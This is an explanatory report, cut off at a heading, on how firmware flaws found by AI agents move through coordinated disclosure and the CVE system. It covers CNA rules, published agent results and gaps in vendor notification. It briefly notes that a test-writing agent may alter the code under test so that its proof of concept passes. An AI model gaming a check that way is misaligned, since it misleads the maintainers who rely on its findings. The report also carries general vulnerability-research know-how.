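# Disclosing firmware vulnerabilities found by AI: do the CVE system and vendor notification work for frontier labs?

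## How does coordinated vulnerability disclosure work, and what does a CVE do?

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder of a security flaw reports it privately to the product's vendor, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The finder may be a person, a company or an AI system. The vendor is the company that sells the product and issues its updates. Much of the written guidance on how finders and vendors should deal with each other comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has relayed reports between them since 1988.

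*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. Coding errors cause many vulnerabilities, but poor design decisions and careless factory settings can also cause them. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability, for instance to make a device run an intruder's commands, and many vulnerabilities never have one.

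Firmware is the software built into a device that runs its hardware. An embedded device, such as a home router, a security camera or a factory pump controller, contains a computer but is made to do some other job. Servers also have firmware in the chips that start them up. Owners can seldom repair firmware themselves, so they wait for the vendor to release a new version and then install it whole. CERT/CC warns that fixing many embedded devices may require a firmware upgrade or even physically replacing the device, and that neither is likely to happen quickly, if at all.

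### One flaw, from discovery to installation

CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* divides coordinated vulnerability disclosure into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Suppose a researcher buys a home router, the R2, from an invented company called Larkfield. She discovers that the router's administration page mishandles overlong input, which lets anyone on the home network take full control of the device without a password. She writes down the model, the firmware version and the steps to reproduce the flaw, finds a security contact at Larkfield, and sends the report privately. An embargo then begins, during which everyone who knows of the flaw agrees to keep it secret.

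Larkfield's engineers reproduce the fault on their own hardware, check their other models, and rank the report against the others in their queue. They also learn that the faulty code belongs to a small open-source web server that several router makers build into their products. Its maintainer, the person who looks after the project, is a volunteer with no customers and no contract with any of these companies. Larkfield tells him, but someone also has to tell the other router makers. They are downstream vendors, companies whose products contain a component that someone else wrote. This is usually the point to bring in a coordinator, a third party such as CERT/CC or the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which relays the report and gets the vendors to agree on one publication date. CERT/CC finds that one-to-one messages stop working as the number of parties grows, and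 that each added party or week makes a leak more likely.

During the embargo, Larkfield reserves the identifier CVE-1900-10417 for the flaw. It can do this because it is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign CVE identifiers within a stated scope. (The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set aside the prefix CVE-1900- for invented examples.) The maintainer fixes the web server, Larkfield builds the fix into new firmware and tests it on each model, and the researcher confirms that the flaw is gone. On the agreed day, Larkfield releases the firmware with an advisory, a public notice that names the affected models, the flaw's consequence and the fixed version. The researcher posts her own account, and Larkfield publishes the CVE record.

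Once a fix is released, someone still has to install it. CERT/CC calls this party the deployer, which for a home router means a household that may never have opened the administration page. In CERT/CC's chart of roles, only the deployer has a task in the deployment phase; the finder, vendor and coordinator have none. This hardly matters for a phone or browser that updates itself, but for firmware, the patch gap (the time between a fix's release and its installation on a device) can be the longest part of the process.

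Real cases depart from this order. CERT/CC reduces the process to two questions: what to do with knowledge of the vulnerability, and who else needs it. Participants keep asking both until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". CERT/CC also reports that many vendors are unprepared for the process. Some are small or new. Others are old engineering firms with strong safety departments but little experience of the internet, which describes many makers of industrial equipment.

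### From quarrel to negotiated embargo

Reporting flaws privately, with an agreed date for publication, is a compromise that took years to reach. CERT/CC began in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disabled a good part of the early internet. At first it took reports in confidence and withheld details until vendors had fixes. Critics complained that vendors, under no pressure, left reports unaddressed for months or years. In 1993 some of these critics gathered on Bugtraq, a mailing list where subscribers published full details of flaws, sometimes with working exploits. They argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already, that owners of affected systems had a right to defend themselves, and that only public embarrassment made vendors act. Vendors replied that full publication armed every attacker before any customer could act. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's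 security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy".

Both sides had valid complaints about each other, and the compromise was to give vendors time to respond before a flaw was published. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy under which the finder contacted the maintainer first and delayed publication for as long as the maintainer kept responding. CERT/CC announced the same year that it would publish after 45 days, whether or not there was a fix. Formal models followed, including Christey and Wysopal's "responsible" disclosure process in 2002 and a framework from the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council in 2004. The word "coordinated" replaced "responsible" after Microsoft adopted it in 2010, partly because finders resented the implication that anyone who published early was irresponsible. CyberScoop noted that by the time CERT/CC published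 its guide in 2017, guidance had already come from the US Justice Department and from a process convened by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. CERT/CC wrote that most vendors and researchers had found a reasonable way to handle disclosure for laptops, desktops and servers. Connected devices had revived the old arguments.

### The two ISO standards

Two international standards cover the vendor's role in coordinated disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147, whose current edition is ISO (2018), describes how a vendor should receive outside reports and publish remedies. It applies to "vendors who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure", so following it is voluntary. INCITS (2019), the American standards committee for information technology, adopted the text unchanged. The adopted text requires a vendor's disclosure policy to include only a preferred contact method. Recommended elements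 include what a report should contain, how to communicate securely and what replies a reporter can expect. A disclosure timeline is optional, even though much of the historical dispute over disclosure was about timing.

ISO/IEC 30111 covers vulnerability handling, the work inside the company between the report and the remedy. The European edition, CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 30111:2020* (2020), lists the phases as preparation, receipt, verification, remedy development, release and post-release. The standard also covers the duties of a product security response team and of the business division that owns the product, and it has a section on supply chains, which is where the Larkfield case would belong. Both 30111 and 29147 address vendors and place no duty on finders. ISO has marked both for revision, and the mark on 30111 (ISO, 2019) dates from September 2025.

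### How a CVE identifier comes about

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The programme began with 321 records in 1999, when security tools and vendors had no shared name for the same flaw. By October 2024 it had more than 240,000, according to the CVE Program (2024). According to the CVE Program's *CVE Services Workshop* (2022), MITRE, a non-profit funded by the US government, assigned every CVE number until 2016, when the programme's board agreed to spread the work among CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counts 510 CNAs from 42 countries. Most are vendors, but research groups, open-source foundations and national response teams can also qualify. Organisations called Roots recruit, train and supervise the CNAs. In April 2026, the two Top-Level Roots above the Roots were CISA, which sponsors the programme, and MITRE, which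 runs it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026).

Whoever wants a number must first go to the CNA whose scope fits best, usually the vendor. The CVE Program calls this a right of first refusal. What follows depends on whether the flaw is already public:

- If it is public and the CNA declines, or does not respond within 72 hours, a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists. If so, it must have another CNA assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.
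- If it is still private, no such clock runs. When the CNA accepts that the flaw is real but will not number it, the finder can ask a CNA of last resort, a body that covers what the others leave out. When the CNA denies that there is a flaw, the finder has to open a dispute.

Since August 2026, a CNA also loses its right of first refusal if it accepts requests only under terms that would hinder assigning a CVE number or publishing a record. Many small router makers are not CNAs. For their products, MITRE, as a CNA of last resort, prefers that the vendor request the number, but it accepts a request from the finder if the vendor is unwilling or can't be reached. The finder must identify what is affected, state the type of flaw, and believe in good faith that the flaw is valid and new.

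Several CVE counting rules affect firmware. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one number, so CVE-1900-10417 would cover every router containing the vulnerable web server, regardless of vendor. The same mistake in separately written code normally gets separate numbers. The CVE Program recommends that CNAs treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. An attack that requires opening the case and attaching wires to a chip does not count as a vulnerability unless the product has a feature meant to resist it, such as a check that allows only approved firmware to start. Vulnerabilities in devices that no longer receive fixes still qualify for a number, and their records carry the tag "unsupported-when-assigned".

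A CVE record needs at least one affected product, the type or cause of the flaw, a description in English, and a public reference other than the record itself. Listing the fixed version is recommended, and a CNA should assign a number whether or not a fix exists. Only one product has to be named, so someone who owns another brand's device with the same web server could search the CVE list for that model and find nothing. An advisory or other public notice must appear before the record or at the same time. After a CNA discloses a number, it has 72 hours to publish the record. Some CNAs miss this deadline, and the CVE Program has a contact form for reporting numbers that are in public use but have no record.

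### Scores and the exploited list

A CVE identifier names a flaw but doesn't rate its severity. That rating usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Its base score runs from 0 to 10 and depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how hard the attack is, what privileges or user mistakes it requires, and how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim loses. The Larkfield flaw is open to anyone on the local network, requires no password or mistake by the owner, and gives the attacker full control. Version 3.1 of the formula adds 5.87 for impact to 2.84 for ease of attack and rounds the sum up to 8.8. If the same page were open to the whole internet, the score would be 9.8. The base score measures how bad an attack would be, not whether anyone is attacking. MITRE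 calls CVSS data "helpful" in a request for a CVE identifier but doesn't require it.

Since November 2021, CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list has recorded flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and US federal civilian agencies have had to fix the listed flaws by set dates. A flaw needs a CVE identifier to get on the list. The US standards institute NIST adds scores and product data to CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database. According to *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry* (2026), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, NIST announced in April 2026 that it would do so only for flaws on the KEV list, in software used by the federal government, or in certain critical software. An unexploited flaw in a consumer router could easily fall outside all three categories.

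### A naming system without a disclosure rule

KEV dates bind the agencies that run the equipment, but the CVE rules set no comparable date for a finder or a vendor. The CVE Program says it neither follows nor requires any particular disclosure policy, and its 72-hour limits start only once a flaw is public. MITRE leaves all coordination to the finder and the vendor, even after someone requests a CVE number. In the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), vulnerability analyst Jerry Gamblin called CVE a naming programme. If the researcher had posted the Larkfield flaw on her blog the evening she found it, she would have broken no CVE rule and might have had her number sooner.

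The CVE rules cover vendor notification only in some cases. They recommend that a CNA make a good-faith effort to notify the supplier before assigning a number to a flaw in someone else's product, though CNAs of last resort may skip this to save effort. A vendor CNA that learns of a flaw in a component it uses must notify the component's supplier if that supplier is also a CNA. First refusal also helps, because a finder who asks a vendor CNA for a number notifies the vendor by asking. The CVE Program's *Researcher Reservation Guidelines* advise finders to contact the vendor before requesting a number. A finder who doesn't want a number can ignore all of this. The private report, the embargo and the disclosure deadline (the number of days after which the finder publishes regardless) rest on custom and any applicable national law.

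AI labs are already partly inside the CVE system. OpenAI runs its own CNA process, and *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026 for software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. That scope does not cover another company's router. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial, would let a lab assign CVE IDs to flaws it finds in other people's products. Unlike the general rules, the pilot requires the lab to notify the supplier or maintainer before it publishes. A human must also validate each finding, and the lab should propose a fix where it can.

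The pilot still sets no disclosure deadline. Its only waiting period is 72 hours, which determines who assigns the CVE ID. After that, a lab may assign the ID and publish the record if the vendor is not a CNA and no other CNA has acted. A lab that gave a router maker three days' notice would satisfy this rule, but the CVE Program also asks participants to minimize avoidable exposure of unfixed flaws, and three days is far too short to build and test new firmware.

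## What can AI agents find in firmware today?

The amount of human validation work in the pilot depends on what the lab's system produces, which can range from a suspicion about a few lines of code to an attack that works on the device. Most published evidence comes from AI agents, which are language models that can run software tools, read the output and choose the next step. Agents have found new flaws in routers, cameras and server chips, some of which now have CVE identifiers. They have also reported many flaws that do not exist.

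### From firmware file to suspected flaw

Many vendors publish firmware updates on their websites, so an agent can often start with the same file that an owner would install. It unpacks the file, which for a router or camera usually holds a small Linux system with hundreds or thousands of programs, scripts, settings and web pages. It then identifies the parts, especially programs that take input from the network and open-source components with known flaws. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) tried agents on firmware. The agents began by listing the open-source projects that an image probably contained, because vendors often ship an old copy that lacks later security fixes.

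Next, the agent reads the code. If the firmware is open source, it can read the original source code, including comments. Many router vendors release only binaries, the machine instructions that the processor runs. An agent has to run these through a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs approximate source code but loses the original names and often gets the types of data wrong. Bajaj and colleagues found that models did poorly on binaries that hadn't been decompiled. When the researchers restored the data types in decompiled Windows drivers, the agents raised far fewer false leads.

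The agent forms a hypothesis from the code, typically that outside input can reach a dangerous operation without an adequate check. Most of the results in routers and similar devices are command injections, where the device runs part of the input as a command, or buffer overflows, where input longer than the space set aside for it overwrites neighbouring memory, as in the Larkfield router. Finally, the agent tests the hypothesis by writing a proof of concept, an input meant to trigger the flaw, and trying it on a physical device or in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's hardware on an ordinary computer.

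The industrial security company Claroty timed most of this process in 2026. Its research group, Team82, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a firmware update for the Zenitel TCIV-3+, a video intercom that controls access to secure areas, and told it to focus on the web service. The agent unpacked the firmware in the first minute and found the web program 30 seconds later. It then recognized that the program was compressed and installed the missing tool to decompress it. After three and a half minutes it was reading decompiled code, and after six and a half it was writing a report. Team82's own analysis of the same intercom had taken several hours.

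Team82 had already disclosed five serious flaws in the web service in November 2025. It gave the agent firmware from before Zenitel's fix and detailed instructions on how to look for flaws. Zenitel already knew about most of what the agent found, but nobody had published the technical details, so the model probably worked them out from the code.

### New flaws in closed binaries

*LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes FirmHive, the system with the largest count of suspected flaws. Using the model DeepSeek-V3.1, it raised 1,802 alerts from a public collection of firmware that researchers have used since 2020. FirmHive searches whole firmware images, and each agent can hand part of its task to new agents, which work on a single directory, file or function. A full search for vulnerabilities took an average of 2.3 hours per image and often involved about 200 agents.

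The paper's summary describes all 1,802 alerts as vulnerabilities, but the researchers checked only 200 of them by hand. Of those, 142 were real and 42 were not, and the published table leaves the other 16 unclassified. If the rest of the alerts were as accurate, about 1,280 of the 1,802 would be real. Of 100 suspected flaws that FirmHive had dismissed, 26 were also real. The 1,802 alerts include flaws that an attacker can exploit only after joining the device's network and logging in, which makes them less severe than the Larkfield flaw. Because the firmware images are several years old, some correct alerts may describe flaws that the vendor fixed long ago.

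*FirmAgent* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) got a cleaner list by first running the firmware and fuzzing it, which means feeding it generated input. In trials, fuzzing reached about 90% of the places where outside data enters the firmware, but only 25% of the dangerous operations further inside. FirmAgent therefore uses fuzzing to locate the entry points and a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to follow the data from there. Another agent then turns each alert into a proof of concept.

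On 14 firmware images from seven vendors, FirmAgent raised 200 alerts, of which 182 were real vulnerabilities (137 buffer overflows and 45 command injections). Of the 182, 140 were previously unknown, and 17 had received CVE identifiers by the time the paper appeared. About 92% of the proofs of concept worked without changes. All 18 false alarms were for buffer overflows. They arose mainly because the relevant variables were defined elsewhere in the program, so the model couldn't compare the input with the space available for it. When Ji and colleagues removed two safeguards, a clean-up of the decompiled code and a second check of each alert, false alarms rose to 60.

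That is strong evidence of new flaws in closed firmware, but only in firmware that runs in an emulator, because Ji and colleagues selected their sample for that. Some of the products were also old, including a version of the Linksys WRT54G, a router from the 2000s. A new flaw in such a device may never get a fix.

Other systems combine models and older tools differently. *PANGOLIN* uses a language model to find web interfaces missing from a device's menus and work out what input each one expects, so that a fuzzer can reach them. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes LIVA, published in May 2026, as a system in which several agents trace outside input through IoT device binaries.

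Both DeepSeek models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, although Zhang and colleagues found little difference among the four models they compared on ten images. Each model produced between 312 and 385 alerts, with precision (the share of alerts that are real) between 68.5% and 73%. But all four came out in 2024 or 2025, so the comparison can't show how much a later generation would add.

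### Firmware with its source code

Some of the most sensitive firmware in servers is open source. A root of trust is a chip, or part of one, that checks a machine's other firmware before letting it run, so a flaw in it undermines everything that depends on it. MacDonald and colleagues built their system, Mjolnir, to examine three open-source root-of-trust projects: Caliptra, for datacentre processors; OpenTitan, whose chips ship in Chromebooks; and OpenPRoT, for the firmware that protects a server's other components.

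Many flaws in such code never cause a crash. Caliptra's firmware, for example, accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was authorised to issue them. An agent can recognise this as an error only if it has information about whom the firmware should trust. Mjolnir therefore gives its agents a description of each project's threats, at most 90 lines long, and a summary of its design. One agent audits each file, another merges duplicates, and a reviewer tries to disprove the remaining findings. An agent then writes a proof of concept for the surviving findings as a test in the project's own test suite. If that agent has changed the code being tested to make the test work, Mjolnir marks the finding as unverified.

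Caliptra's maintainers judged the findings without knowing which system or model had produced them. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, all 24 findings from three runs on Caliptra's main firmware counted as real. Single agents using the same model without Mjolnir's review stages had a precision of 67% to 79%. With Gemini 4 Argon, 10 of 12 sampled findings were real, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5, all three were. In the other five targets, including one chip design, maintainers confirmed 27 of 29 findings. *MJOLNIR* reports a total of 64 previously unknown flaws, but this counts some more than once because the runs on Caliptra's main firmware overlapped.

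The maintainers often disagreed. On the 56 findings that more than one of them judged, they agreed 51% of the time, which is no better than chance given how their verdicts were distributed. One reviewer was more willing to count missing protective code as a flaw, while another gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit it without relying on another flaw. MacDonald and colleagues settled the 26 disputes themselves, 20 of them in favour of the finding. Vendors can disagree with a lab in the same way, and if a vendor CNA takes the stricter view, the lab may have to go through a CVE dispute.

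### What known flaws can measure

A search for new flaws can't show how many the agent missed, since nobody knows how many there were, so researchers test agents on known flaws. MacDonald and colleagues listed 34 security flaws that Caliptra's developers had fixed after the training data of the two Gemini models ended, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes. Mjolnir found 10 of them with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. The 17 included all five flaws that had CVE identifiers.

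Flash's agents had initially spotted 18 of the 34, but the reviewer wrongly dismissed eight of them. Sceptical review spares maintainers false reports but also discards real flaws. Results also varied between runs. In five scans of the same Caliptra firmware with the same model, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one scan. A single scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe.

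The security researcher stigward ran a similar test on a consumer router, the TOTOLINK T10, using a tool called PRIZM ZERO. Another researcher had reported five memory flaws in the program behind the router's web interface, all with CVE numbers from 2025. Conventional analysis scripts produced 236 candidates. An agent cut these to 99, and merging duplicates left 35. These included four of the five known flaws, and the fifth was not present in the firmware version tested. Manual review found 27 real flaws and eight false positives. Two genuine command injections had also been lost in the merging because each was next to a buffer overflow in the same piece of code.

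At least 11 of the 27 real flaws matched existing CVE records, and some matched several records from different years. Some of the others may also be known already, because some CVE descriptions were too vague to match against the code. A lab that wants to report only new flaws therefore has to search the CVE list for each one, and may still report a flaw the vendor already knows about.

The agents in these tests were also less independent than they appear. Team82 pointed its agent at the web service, and stigward chose a program in which someone had just found five flaws. An agent given an unfamiliar device has to decide where to look, as FirmHive's agents did, and its results are likely to be less clear-cut.

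| Work | Model | Material | Findings people checked | Real | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Binaries, scripts and settings | 200 of 1,802 | 142 | Manual review |
| Ji and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Binaries | 200 | 182 | Proofs of concept |
| stigward | Not named | One binary | 35 | 27 | Manual review and emulation |
| MacDonald and colleagues, Caliptra main firmware | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Source code | 24 | 24 | Maintainers' judgment, disputes settled by the researchers |
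| MacDonald and colleagues, five other targets | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Source code | 29 | 27 | Maintainers' judgment, disputes settled by the researchers |

The rows can't be read as a ranking because the systems were tested differently. Mjolnir's agents had the source code and a description of each project's threats, while FirmHive's had neither and searched the whole firmware image. The standard for a real flaw also differed, since a missing safeguard could count for Mjolnir, whereas FirmHive's reviewers asked whether an attacker could exploit each finding.

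### From a plausible report to a confirmed flaw

A false report can be as convincing as a true one. One of stigward's false positives described a value as "fully attacker-controlled" and the flaw as high-severity. But the only code that supplied the value always passed the same text, the name of a wireless interface. A person can catch this by tracing where the value comes from, but has to do so for every report.

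Running a proof of concept removes many such mistakes, though it can introduce others. Mjolnir ran all its tests on an ordinary computer, with software standing in for the physical chips. One test made an access that the software allowed but the real hardware blocks, so two maintainers rejected the finding. Valid findings can also lack a working proof. Maintainers confirmed three of the four findings in OpenTitan and OpenPRoT that had none. The test setup couldn't run the code in question.

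Bajaj and colleagues saw a similar problem in web applications, where testing is much easier than in firmware. Their agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 applications, each with a proof of concept that the agents had run on a local copy. A further round of automated sorting removed about half, and human reviewers still found many false positives among the rest. Some of the reported flaws existed only in the test environment, and others were intended behavior.

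For firmware, the researchers used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and let the agents ask people for help. The agents asked for a Bluetooth sniffer, a device that records radio traffic, suggested brands and models to buy, and needed someone to handle the Bluetooth devices while they installed the recording software. In one firmware image, an agent found blank encryption keys in the code and reported a flaw in the Bluetooth encryption. It withdrew the report because the recorded traffic was not encrypted and the firmware's configuration never activated the code with the blank keys. The remaining findings are still under embargo, so the paper gives no count of firmware flaws and is better evidence of how agents work than of how much they find.

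An agent used by security researcher Quentin Kaiser found vulnerabilities in a Netgear cable modem and developed working exploits against the live device, according to a summary by PentesterLab (2026), a security training company. Kaiser first had to get access to the hardware, connect a decompiler and debugging tools, and write guidance for that particular modem. PentesterLab expects agents to save the most time after this setup, because much of the work on a device consists of installing firmware, waiting for a restart, reconnecting and collecting logs, which an agent can repeat all night.

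In the published examples, an agent finds a suspected flaw in a firmware file within minutes or hours. Buying the right model in the right hardware revision and setting it up for testing can now easily take longer. The lab also needs a separate device for each model, so if an agent examines firmware from 50 router models in a night, the lab may have to buy 50 routers. Industrial controllers and servers cost far more, and a failed test can leave one unable to start.

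A lab can avoid that cost by sending the vendor an unconfirmed report, but then the vendor has to check it. If the reports were as accurate as FirmHive's alerts, up to 29 in 100 would describe flaws that do not exist, and Larkfield's engineers would have to investigate all 100 to find out which. Larkfield owns every model, has the source code and knows which settings it ships, so it can probably settle a doubtful case faster than the lab. But it may have only a few engineers who can do this, and each false report leaves them less time for real ones. The volunteer who maintains the web server may not own any of the affected routers to test on.

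A well-funded lab has little excuse for not buying a cheap consumer device and trying the attack on it. If the lab can't reasonably obtain the equipment, the next best evidence is a proof of concept in an emulator, provided the report names the firmware version and describes what the emulator left out. If the agent only read the code, the lab should say so, so that the vendor can decide which reports to test first.

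## Who has to be told, and what if nobody answers?

A lab that has confirmed a flaw in a router has to decide who should get the report, because the company whose name is on the case may have written very little of the firmware. A chip maker usually sells its processors with a software development kit, which contains a working Linux system, drivers and often a sample administration page. A contract manufacturer designs the circuit board, adapts the kit to it, and may sell the same design to several brands. Each brand adds its own logo, settings and features. Open-source projects supply much of the rest.

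Suppose the Larkfield R2 was made this way. If Larkfield wrote the flawed code, one report is enough. If the contract manufacturer wrote it, Larkfield has to wait for the manufacturer's fix, while other brands sell products with the same flaw under names that the lab has no reason to look up. If the flaw is in the chip maker's kit, dozens of brands may be affected, and the chip maker may know only the manufacturers that bought its chips. Internet providers can add another step. ISPreview, a British broadband news site, pointed out that a provider may put its own firmware on a vendor's hardware, so even the exact model doesn't always show which software is inside.

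A firmware supplier's fix can fail to reach the products that use its code. AMI writes the firmware that starts many PCs and servers. According to CERT/CC's *SMM callout vulnerabilities identified in Gigabyte UEFI firmware modules* (2025), flaws that AMI said it had already fixed reappeared in firmware from the computer maker Gigabyte, where they could let an attacker run code beneath the operating system. SecurityWeek reported that tens of products had the flaws, and that AMI had first handled them through private disclosures. A private notice leaves no public record that a downstream vendor's engineers or an outside finder could check. A month later, CERT/CC published another AMI flaw in *SMM Memory Corruption Vulnerability in the AMI Aptio's SMM Module* (2025) and told users to install updates from their own computer's vendor.

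### How many affected models go unnamed

*Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street* (Tay, Nath and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) measured how many vulnerable devices this process leaves out. The researchers, led from Arizona State University, took flaws that were already public and looked for other devices that had them.

Their system, BucketLeak, began with 9,156 firmware images from eight vendors. They got 3,569 of them to run in an emulator, covering 566 router and camera models. They also assembled 54 exploit scripts. Twenty-six came from routersploit, a public collection of attacks on routers. The team wrote the other 28 from CVE records of 2019 to 2025, choosing only flaws that an average programmer could write an exploit for in less than a day. Then they ran every script against every working image, nearly 193,000 combinations.

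A script scored a hit if it ran a command on the emulated device, crashed a program or stopped the web server from responding. In 393 of the 3,708 hits, the script had run a command, which Tay and colleagues accepted as proof. A crash is weaker evidence, because an emulated device can crash for reasons unrelated to the script. The researchers inspected the 50 images with the most hits by hand and threw out 27 that were not running properly. For the remaining crashes, they compared the program's state with that of a device known to have the flaw, and discarded those that differed too much.

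This left 2,191 hits, many on successive firmware versions of the same device model. Merging these gave 467 device-exploit pairs, each with one model and one exploit that works on it.

| Result | Device-exploit pairs | Models | Such devices visible online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit works on at least one firmware version | 467 | 312 | Not given |
| Vendor had not disclosed it | 422 | 290 | 1.71 million |
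| Not disclosed, and works on the latest firmware | 260 | 181 | 1.04 million |

Vendors had therefore acknowledged only 45 of the 467 pairs. Of the other 422, 22 appeared in a CVE record or a researcher's write-up, and the remaining 400 appeared nowhere. The online figures come from ZoomEye, a search engine for internet-connected devices, which the team queried weekly for four weeks in 2025. The estimate of 1.04 million has a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.24 million. Most of the exposed devices are end-of-life models.

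The Netgear flaw CVE-2017-6334 shows how vulnerable models can go unreported or unfixed. The researcher who found it reported four models. Netgear confirmed one and dismissed the other three, one of which it said did not exist. Netgear's own tests found six more vulnerable models, all end-of-life. BucketLeak's exploit worked on another five that nobody had mentioned. Only one of the 15 models received a fix.

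This is because vendors reuse code. A 2024 CVE record describes a flaw in one Asus router, the RT-AC68U. Tay and colleagues found the same flaw in the RT-AC58U, which was still getting updates that December. In the two routers' web servers, 60% of the functions shared more than 95% of their code. Reporting flaws model by model can also produce too many CVE identifiers. Two D-Link routers had a flaw in the same function and got separate identifiers more than two years apart, although the CVE Program's counting rules call for one.

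The researchers describe their count as a lower bound. Their 54 exploits are a small sample, since a search for "router" on the CVE website returns about 2,400 results. They covered only eight brands, and about 61% of the images they collected would not run in the emulator. ZoomEye also misses most home routers because they aren't directly visible from the internet. The results are of little use for comparing vendors. For example, none of the 34 TP-Link models was vulnerable, but only two of the 54 exploits were written for TP-Link.

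Other errors inflate the count. When the team rechecked 60 of the 422 undisclosed pairs by hand, it confirmed 47, or 78%, although the paper prints 81.7%. At that rate, about 330 of the 422 would be correct. Nine of the 13 failures were crashes in unrelated code, where the script had triggered a different flaw. The researchers also assumed that if the latest firmware was vulnerable, all earlier versions were too. The 422 may therefore be somewhat too high for the 566 models tested, but the total for routers and cameras in general is almost certainly far larger.

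Vendors sometimes know about flaws that remain undisclosed. TP-Link publishes advisories only for flaws that its own team rates critical. In June 2025 a CVE record named D-Link's DIR-632 router and linked to a working exploit. By the end of September D-Link had published neither an advisory nor a fix, and more than 150,000 of the routers were visible through ZoomEye.

### What a coordinator can do

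Many routers contain dnsmasq, a small open-source program that looks up internet addresses for the devices on a home network. CERT/CC's *dnsmasq contains several vulnerabilities* (2026) covers six flaws in it. CERT/CC told the project on 10 February 2026 and most of the Linux distributors on its list two days later. It told ASUS, Cisco, Netgear and TP-Link on 23 February and published the flaws on 11 May.

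CERT/CC's notice lists 33 organisations. Seven had confirmed that they were affected, one had ruled it out, and the other 25 had the status "unknown", including all four of those router makers. Someone with a TP-Link router therefore can't learn from the notice whether it is affected. D-Link, Linksys and Tenda are not on the list. Synology, which makes storage devices and routers, is also listed as "unknown", even though it wrote the day after publication that two of the flaws should affect its products.

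CERT@VDE, a German coordinator for industrial vendors, covered the same dnsmasq flaws in a separate advisory for six industrial products, with its own list of fixed firmware versions. This division of labour is sensible, but it means no single notice lists every affected device.

Coordinating disclosure takes a lot of effort even when it goes well. Simon Kelley, who maintains dnsmasq, wrote in an announcement reposted by Dulaunoy (2026), in *[Dnsmasq-discuss] Security* that AI-based research had brought him months of bug reports, with "so many duplicates". He called the effort needed to coordinate an embargo and prepare fixes for older versions "huge" for everyone involved. He now wants to fix most bugs in public straight away and give vendors advance notice only of the serious ones. Router makers would then learn about many flaws at the same time as attackers.

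Coordinators can't make a vendor reply, either. RDK-B is an open-source platform for broadband gateways, the boxes that connect homes to an internet provider. Two researchers found five flaws in its administration page, including one that lets an attacker log in as an administrator. CERT/CC notified the project on 15 June, could not reach it, and published the flaws on 19 August without a fix (*RDK-B WebUI contains multiple vulnerabilities*, 2026). The notice lists only RDK, not the companies that build gateways on it.

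CERT/CC contacted Tenda, a Chinese router maker, on 19 May 2026 about a hidden password that gives full control of several of its routers. It heard nothing and published on 6 July. CERT/CC's *Tenda firmware (multiple versions) contains hidden authentication backdoor* (2026) records that Tenda answered on 31 July, confirming the flaw and saying that it had released fixed firmware for all affected models. Publication probably helped, though one case can't prove it. CERT/CC had named five firmware versions, but Tom's Hardware's *Hidden backdoor in Tenda routers goes unpatched as company ignores warnings* noted that these were just the ones the researcher had reported. So for more than three weeks, nobody outside Tenda could say which other models had the password.

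For industrial equipment, the main public channel in the United States is CISA's series of industrial advisories, each typically covering one vendor's product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities Hit Record Highs* reports 508 advisories for 2025, covering 2,155 CVE identifiers. But the series is far from complete. The security company Forescout counted 134 vendors that had published flaws without a matching CISA advisory, and rated 61% of the flaws outside CISA's series high or critical.

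This format works badly for shared components. On 22 September 2026 CISA published two advisories on lwIP, open-source networking code that many embedded devices contain. One of the flaws scores 9.8. The security company Trout pointed out that the fix is a change in the project's source code. A factory can't install that on a pump controller. The factory has to find out which of its devices contain lwIP and then wait for each vendor to release new firmware.

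AI makes these routing problems more common. At a CVE Program forum in July 2026, Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools were finding flaws in dependencies and abandoned projects that nobody was clearly responsible for. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat, a Linux company, said that inconsistent names and missing identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component to the products that contain it, and recommended that vendors list their components with a standard identifier for each one's source. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot, launched in April 2026, for showing how a component's flaw affects the products that suppliers build with it. The pilot might resolve some of those "unknowns", but only for suppliers that are CNAs.

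### Vendors that cannot be reached

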